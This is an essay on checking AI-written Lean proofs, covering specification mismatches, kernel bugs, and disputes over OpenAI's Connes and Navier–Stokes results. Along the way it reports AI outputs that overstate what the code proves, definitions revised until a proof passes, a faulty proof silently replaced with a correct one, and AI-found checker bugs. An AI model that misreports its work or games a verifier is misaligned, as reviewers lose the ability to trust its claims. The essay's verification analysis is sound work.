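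When a second line of reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the first, the reviewer has better evidence for the conclusion, though not always for the original reasoning. Dirac's theory confirmed Sommerfeld's formula for the energy levels of hydrogen without confirming the elliptical orbits he had used to derive it. The second line of reasoning also shouldn't share the doubtful step. Two calculations that both assume suppliers fail independently will agree with each other, but both will be wrong about a dock strike, which can stop several suppliers at once.

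A third test is to apply the same argument to a case where its conclusion is false. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and the function has a symmetry about that line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described another function that has a similar symmetry but also has zeros off the line. A proof of the hypothesis that uses only the symmetry would also work for their function, so it must contain a mistake. A reviewer who can't follow the proof can still ask the system which step fails for the other function.

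The supply-risk report fails a test of this kind. Suppose it argues that a firm with four equal suppliers would keep three-quarters of its deliveries after a factory fire. The same argument would apply to the firm with four brokers and a single factory, where the conclusion is false, so it lacks a premise about where the goods are made.

This test misses mistakes unrelated to the difference between the two cases. On a torus, some maps need seven colours, so a proof that four are enough has to fail there. Kempe's proof fails there at its first step, because on a torus every country can have six neighbours. It therefore passes the test, and the mistake in the double swap shows up only when someone carries out the swaps on a map like Heawood's.

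## Machine-checked proofs that rest on the AI's own definitions

The proof checker Lean would have rejected the double swap in Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. It also checks every step of a long argument, so small doubts about each step don't add up to a large one. But Lean applies whatever definitions the file contains, and the reader still has to work out what they mean.

Suppose the supply-risk system translates its report into Lean and announces that Lean has accepted the chain rule for spread numbers. The reviewer already knows of a firm that breaks the rule, and can therefore tell, without reading the proof, that the file must contain a different theorem. Perhaps the code defines "spread" as the exponential of entropy, or assumes that all suppliers have the same port spread. The theorem would be true in either case, but it wouldn't support the report.

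The reader has to check the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean together with every definition it uses. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) points out that once Lean has accepted a complete proof, even a bizarre helper lemma can't make a faithful theorem false. The reader therefore has to check the definition of a coined concept only if the concept appears in the formal statement.

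Nielsen, a critic of the Riemann proof, noticed that its code contains a condition that is meant to be geometric but that everything satisfies, because it is defined as "true". Nielsen concluded that the code doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the code and confirmed the observation, but rejected the conclusion because the final theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis. Schiller also traced the nearly 1.5 million named items on which the proof depends. The proof passes the empty condition along, but Schiller detected no step that extracts information from it.

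Schiller illustrates this with a certificate for a number n that has two parts, one stating "true" and the other stating n = 2 + 3. Someone who has this certificate for 5 can conclude that 5 = 2 + 3 from the second part alone. The first part contributes nothing to the conclusion but doesn't invalidate it, so the fact that the Riemann proof passes Lean's check is no evidence that the proof depends on the geometric idea.

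### Buzzard's four questions

In the November post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the actual checking?

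The first question can be hard to answer even when the statement is short. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3. This version is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss, and Lean accepts the statement as well-formed even though nobody can prove it.

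In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. Readers also need to be careful with OpenAI's December papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

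Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Schiller needed 52 hours on 20 cores to compile the Riemann proof.

The third question arises because a file can compile even when a proof is incomplete. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, or add the missing claim as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and for the Riemann proof it lists only the three that Mathlib uses throughout.

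Kernel bugs are rare, but AI systems have become good at finding them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did an outdated version of an independent checker. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the two programs had unrelated bugs, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received the report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of the four has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

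The last three questions can now be answered largely by running software. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file after two files that no longer compiled were repaired. However, thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files prove.

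### Why a proof is evidence for its own statement

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions a reader would have to check. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

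This isn't circular. The theorem asserts that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defines one sporadic group wrongly, so that the definition yields some other group, the real one is missing from the list. The theorem is then false, and Lean won't accept any proof of it. Anyone who tried to prove the mistaken version of Fermat's theorem would discover the mistake in the same way.

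But a proof can't reveal a mistake that makes a theorem weaker. The theorem would still be true if Axiom's list included extra groups or if the definition of "simple" were too strict. If someone formalized Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a short proof, since Fermat himself proved the case n = 4. Mickus and Petkevičius found such weakened statements when they audited a joint project on fast multiplication. Five of its ten parts were labeled "Proved", but two of those covered only special cases.

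How strongly a proof supports the accuracy of a formal statement therefore depends on which mistakes are likely. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the statement misrepresents the intended claim, and that 80% of possible mistakes would make it false. After a proof, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If only 20% of possible mistakes would make the statement false, the chance falls only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. The second case is more realistic for a system that keeps revising its definitions until the proof goes through, because the revisions remove the mistakes that block a proof and leave the others.

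Special cases can catch some of the mistakes that remain. For the sporadic groups, a reviewer could ask for Lean proofs that each definition gives a group with the published number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest.

### The release of August 2026

Two months before its 722 papers, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. It put the formal statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the twelve statement files 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. In software, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines that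 people have to trust, a similar ratio of 250 to 1.

The statement files are short but not easy to read. They contain 38 theorems and 218 definitions of their own, even though every file imports Mathlib. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems. Another, on a problem that matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own version of the class NP. Two files need only three definitions each. The project's records give its review status as "agent-reviewed", so they don't show that a human expert compared the definitions with the usual ones, though someone may have done so without recording it.

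Kallel and El Louadi distinguish six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended one:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, a constant may depend on the packing, but the intended theorem needs one constant for all packings |
| A substitute for the real target | The same project proved a statement about finite containers and left the step to infinite space to an informal argument |
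| A local definition of a standard notion | The 218 definitions in OpenAI's statement files |
| A narrower range of cases | A condition in the Connes file covers only representations in one of Lean's "universes" |
| A condition proved for a doubtful construction | The dispute over the groups in the Connes counterexample |
| A local model of computation | The Turing machines in the cryptography file |

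The first is the easiest to overlook. It is trivially true that for every firm there is some number that its spread number doesn't exceed. Putting "there is some number" before "for every firm" turns this into the false claim that a single number is an upper limit for all firms.

### The Connes rigidity counterexample

One of the ten August results is a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. One can build from any group an algebra called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this doesn't happen for groups that satisfy two conditions:

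- **Infinite conjugacy classes.** The conjugates of an element g are the elements hgh⁻¹. Every element except the identity must have infinitely many.
- **Property (T).** Roughly, if the group acts on a Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, often of infinite dimension) and moves some vectors of length one by as little as we like, then it must leave some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

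OpenAI's model constructed different groups with the same algebra, and Lean accepted the proof that they meet both conditions. Within about a day, a critique appeared under the name J. L. Nielsen, which is also on the later critique of the Riemann proof. Its abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, claims "two independent paths to failure" and says the conjecture is still open. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Nielsen argued that one of the groups meets neither condition and that the lemmas about conjugacy classes concern a transformed object instead of the group itself. Nielsen admitted not having checked from the code whether the second group has infinite conjugacy classes.

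The report gives three possible explanations. The code's definition of property (T) might not match the standard one, a proof about part of the group might have passed as a proof about all of it, or the group in the code might differ from the one OpenAI described in writing. The first would undermine the result. Lean rules out the second, because it would reject a lemma applied to the wrong object. The third would be a fault in the written description but not in the result, because any groups with the right properties refute the conjecture, however they are described.

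Kallel and El Louadi put the dispute in the fifth row of their table and say that reading the formal statement alone can't settle it. That seems too pessimistic, because they found that the formal statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the lemmas cover the groups in the theorem. Nielsen's objections were also written in Lean and compiled. Unless Lean has a bug, it can't prove both that a group has infinite conjugacy classes and that it doesn't, so the two pieces of code must be about different groups or use different definitions.

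Kallel and El Louadi raise one specific question about the file's 22 local definitions, without calling it a defect. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the file defines property (T) using only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This restriction makes no difference for a countable group. If the group violates property (T) on some enormous space, we can pick a sequence of vectors that the group moves less and less, and keep only the subspace generated by these vectors and their images. The group also violates property (T) on this subspace, which is small enough to have a copy in every universe.

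A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators found what looked like an error in the critique's group theory. Kallel and El Louadi also report doubts about its origin, because the author's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website and the text seemed to be machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right. After four weeks there was no public sign that a specialist had read the 223 lines of the statement and explained what they mean.

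The conjecture is false in its original form, and the disproof no longer depends on OpenAI's code alone. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, August 2026) separately disproves it and distinguishes it from a narrower conjecture about a special class of groups. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a conditional Lean version of Zhou's counterexample. According to MathWorld, OpenAI's construction gives a stronger result, that infinitely many different groups of this kind can share one algebra.

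### The Navier–Stokes proof on paper and in Lean

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The theorem has two proofs, one in Lean and one in a written paper, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen) shows that they differ. Scientific American reported that the check in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct, which is right for the theorem but not necessarily for the written proof.

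They begin with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1,

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1, so the factorization is wrong. Astra wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the written proof is as wrong as before. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns of the same danger when people use Lean to mark written proofs, because a strong prover may reach the goal by its own route and pass over the error.

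In the Navier–Stokes paper, Lemma 8.6 is about undoing a derivative. To control m derivatives of the result, the written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Each extra derivative shrinks the contribution of a high frequency k by one power of |k|, and undoing the derivative increases it by one power, so four extra derivatives leave 1/|k|³ and five leave 1/|k|⁴. Both arguments work because the sum of 1/|k|ˢ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite whenever s is above 2. The written lemma is stronger because it needs fewer derivatives, and Lean hasn't checked it.

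The second mismatch is more serious. The paper bounds an effect of the pressure by an expression that contains one measure of the flow. The Lean bound contains an additional measure and has a substantially different proof, and the paper's estimates don't convert one bound into the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI had described the code as formalizing the results in its papers, which doesn't imply that the code uses the same arguments. No public reply from the company had surfaced by early December.

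They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result applies to a method that must work for every text, so one can still compare two particular estimates. When they asked Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, it found the fifth derivative in under four minutes.

A reader who needs only the final theorem can ignore these differences, but they matter to someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere or to learn from the paper why fluids blow up. They also matter for a coined concept, because the Lean proof may never use the concept that the written argument depends on. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) grades such differences by comparing Lean proofs with Euclid's. It gives the top mark of 5 only to a Lean proof that represents every essential step of the textbook proof.

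### Fetzer's regress

One might hope to have a program check that a formal statement matches the original question. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that formal verification can't do this, because it establishes relations only between formal objects. Fetzer was writing about programs and the physical machines that run them. Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics:

1. Let S be a formal statement and Q the question that people had in mind.
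2. A program can compare S only with something formal, so somebody has to write a formal version of Q. Call it S′.
3. The program may confirm that S and S′ agree. But does S′ match Q?

At some point a person has to judge whether the code expresses what people meant, because another formal version would raise the same question.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise three objections to OpenAI's October release, including specification and regress. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem earns belief as people read, criticize and use it, and they see the release as separating solving problems from understanding them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked but regards this as basically an appeal to authority.

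The regress shows that a person has to judge, but the judgement doesn't have to be difficult. Comparing a file of 60 definitions with the literature is hard, but a person can easily see that the effective number of suppliers should be 4 when four suppliers have equal shares, and Lean can confirm that the definition gives 4. The Liquid Tensor Experiment used a folder of examples to break a hard judgement into easier ones like this. The instructions for an AI auditor in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) also suggest testing definitions on special cases.

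Authors can also make the comparison easier. They can use Mathlib's definitions wherever these exist, which Kallel and El Louadi recommend even if the files get longer. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption it expresses in the paper, and marks any hypotheses that the paper doesn't state, so an author can confirm them one by one without reading the Lean proof. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that shows which Lean theorem proves which statement, and whether it does so "as stated" or in another form. It also notes small departures, such as a definition that requires a degree of at least 7 where the paper requires 5.

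AI judges can help with a first pass, but they make different kinds of errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weakened statement but recognized only 52.4% of the good ones. Sol's approvals would therefore be more reliable, but a reviewer who relied on them would still have to read about half of the good statements. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name the person who compared the formal statement with the question, and to credit that work separately from refereeing the proof.

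When an AI has coined the concept, the reviewer has less to check its definition against. Mathematicians understood property (T) long before OpenAI's file defined it, but nobody has a prior understanding of the spread number to compare with a Lean definition. It is better to ask the system for a theorem that doesn't mention the concept. Such a version always exists, because a properly defined term can be replaced by its definition, though the result may be long. For example, if a Lean theorem states that a certain firm's largest supplier has less than half the orders, the purchasing manager can compare that with the order book, whether or not the proof uses spread numbers.
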